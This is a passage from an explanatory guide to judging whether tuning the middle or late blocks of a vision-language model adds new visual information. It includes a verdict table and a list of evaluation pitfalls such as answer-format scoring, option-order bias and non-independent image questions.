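| Middle beats its own mismatched version, while late does not | Middle gains on paired photographs; a probe can read the detail at the cut only after the middle blocks have changed | New information from the image |
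| Late and mismatched both beat the untuned model, even in the required form | No test without images yet | Undecided |
| The interval includes both zero and a gain large enough to matter, or the seeds or checks disagree | Any | Undecided |

"New information" here means information that did not previously reach the late blocks in a usable form. Because the blocks before the cut are frozen, late tuning cannot add new information in this sense with one-word answers, though it might with longer ones. The conclusion that a model has gained new information is more reliable if a probe stronger than a linear one also fails to find the detail before the middle blocks have changed.

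A test without images can show how to interpret the fourth row. If the gain remains, the model has become better at guessing. If the gain disappears, the model probably reasons better about what it sees by making better use of information already present.

The five scores alone leave the invented model's case undecided. It would move to the second row if the 2-point lead held across seeds, the late version also beat the untuned model in the required form and on paired photographs, and a probe could read the relevant details at the cut.

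### Mistakes that spoil the verdict

- Scoring the form of the answer. In Qi and Wang's study, the official MMBench program could not read 7.4% of the untuned model's responses but only 1.2% of the tuned model's. This created a gain of 6.5 points that vanished with better answer extraction. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) offers a useful precaution: it examines every answer that training corrected and separates changes in content from changes in form.
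- Using only one order of the answer options. Chodavarapu found that the benchmark's own order made LLaVA-1.5's gain look twice as large as it was and hid the gain of another model, Idefics2, because the two prefer different options when unsure.
- Testing only on questions that the untuned model got wrong. Qi and Wang's tuned model answered 82.8% of such question pairs correctly, but a simple classifier that used only the wording managed 73.2%. On pairs with negated questions, the tuned model corrected 88.9% of the earlier failures, while its accuracy on pairs chosen regardless of failure fell from 88.7% to 79.7%.
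- Trusting the reference answers. When one of the authors checked 100 of the model's supposed failures by hand, the stored answer was wrong in 37.
- Keeping the wording of the training questions. Rewording the test lowered the same model's success on earlier spatial failures from 92.9% to 76.8%.
- Mistaking a failed training run for a limit of the late blocks. In the first version of Chodavarapu's training code, 97% of the positions that counted towards the loss were placeholders for the image. LLaVA-NeXT's counting score fell from 63.1% to 12.6%. A failed run of this kind, confined to the late blocks, could look like proof that they cannot learn.
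- Counting questions about the same image as independent. Wang's 2,000 questions used only 1,440 distinct images. If a model misreads one scan, it may get every question about that scan wrong, so resampling whole images gives a more honest interval.
- Looking only at the average. In Wang's experiment, accuracy barely changed, but the share of questions on which swapping the image changed the answer fell by 5.6 points. Accuracy with the wrong image rose from 31.25% to 34.55%. The tuned model was about as accurate as before and depended less on the picture.
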